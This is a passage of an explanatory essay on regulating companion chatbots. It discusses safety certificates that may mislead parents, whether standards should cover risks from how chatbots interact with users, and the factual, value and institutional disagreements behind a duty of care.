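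Australia already has an online safety code that covers companion chatbots, so a narrow law on frontier companies would still leave users of those chatbots with some protection. Independent evaluation and incident reporting could cover emotional harm as well as hacking if lawmakers defined an incident broadly enough. Psychologists who study dependence would not otherwise be working on biological weapons, so their work on chatbots would not take experts away from that problem. Committee time is a more serious constraint, and CEN and CENELEC have already postponed some new proposals to finish the standards for the AI Act.

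A certificate could also persuade people that a chatbot is safer than it is. A parent may take approval of a company's procedures as a promise that the app will not harm a child. Companies may also do only the safety work that an auditor can see. Saeri and colleagues cite research on environmental and social reporting, which found that companies may disclose their practices instead of changing them.

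Leaving interaction risks out of the standard could make this problem worse. A chatbot could then receive a safety certificate for its filters and security without anyone examining its effect on users, and the same parent would draw the same conclusion. One remedy is to require every certificate to list untested risks, though many people would probably not read the list.

### Facts, values and institutions

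Saeri and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disagreement among their experts. Disagreements about who is vulnerable were mostly factual, so better evidence could in principle resolve them, while those about who is responsible depended mostly on value judgments, such as how much blame a company far back in the supply chain deserves. The dispute about standards includes both kinds, as well as disagreement about which institutions should decide.

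| Question | Kind of disagreement | What might resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| How many people do companion chatbots make dependent? | Facts | Trials that last longer than a month, and company records with known error rates |
| Could a persuasive model cause harm severe enough for OpenAI's or Google's framework? | Facts, with little evidence yet | Experiments in high-stakes settings and reports of real incidents |
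| Do safety certificates mislead buyers? | Facts | An experiment that compares certificates with and without a list of untested risks |
| May a chatbot flatter an adult who wants flattery? | Values | Evidence can show the consequences, but not whether to allow it |
| How much harm to a few users is acceptable if many benefit? | Values | A political decision |
| Should lawmakers, courts, committees or companies set the limits? | Institutions | Partly, comparisons between places that choose differently |

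More evidence would reduce the disagreement between Fraser and Ambrose but not end it. Suppose a year-long trial found that a companion chatbot made 90 of every 100 teenagers slightly happier and left one seriously dependent on it. Ambrose could reasonably conclude that parents should watch for signs of dependence and adjust the settings, while Fraser could just as reasonably hold that the company should act, because it has the data and can change the product.

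They would also still disagree about a duty of care. Ambrose objects that the duty is vague, so a company cannot know in advance what it requires. Fraser and colleagues see an advantage in leaving the duty open-ended, because nobody can list every way a relationship with a chatbot may go wrong. A formal standard could reduce this disagreement by describing reasonable care for known risks and leaving the rest to the legal duty. Courts would still have to decide whether a company that followed the standard had done enough.
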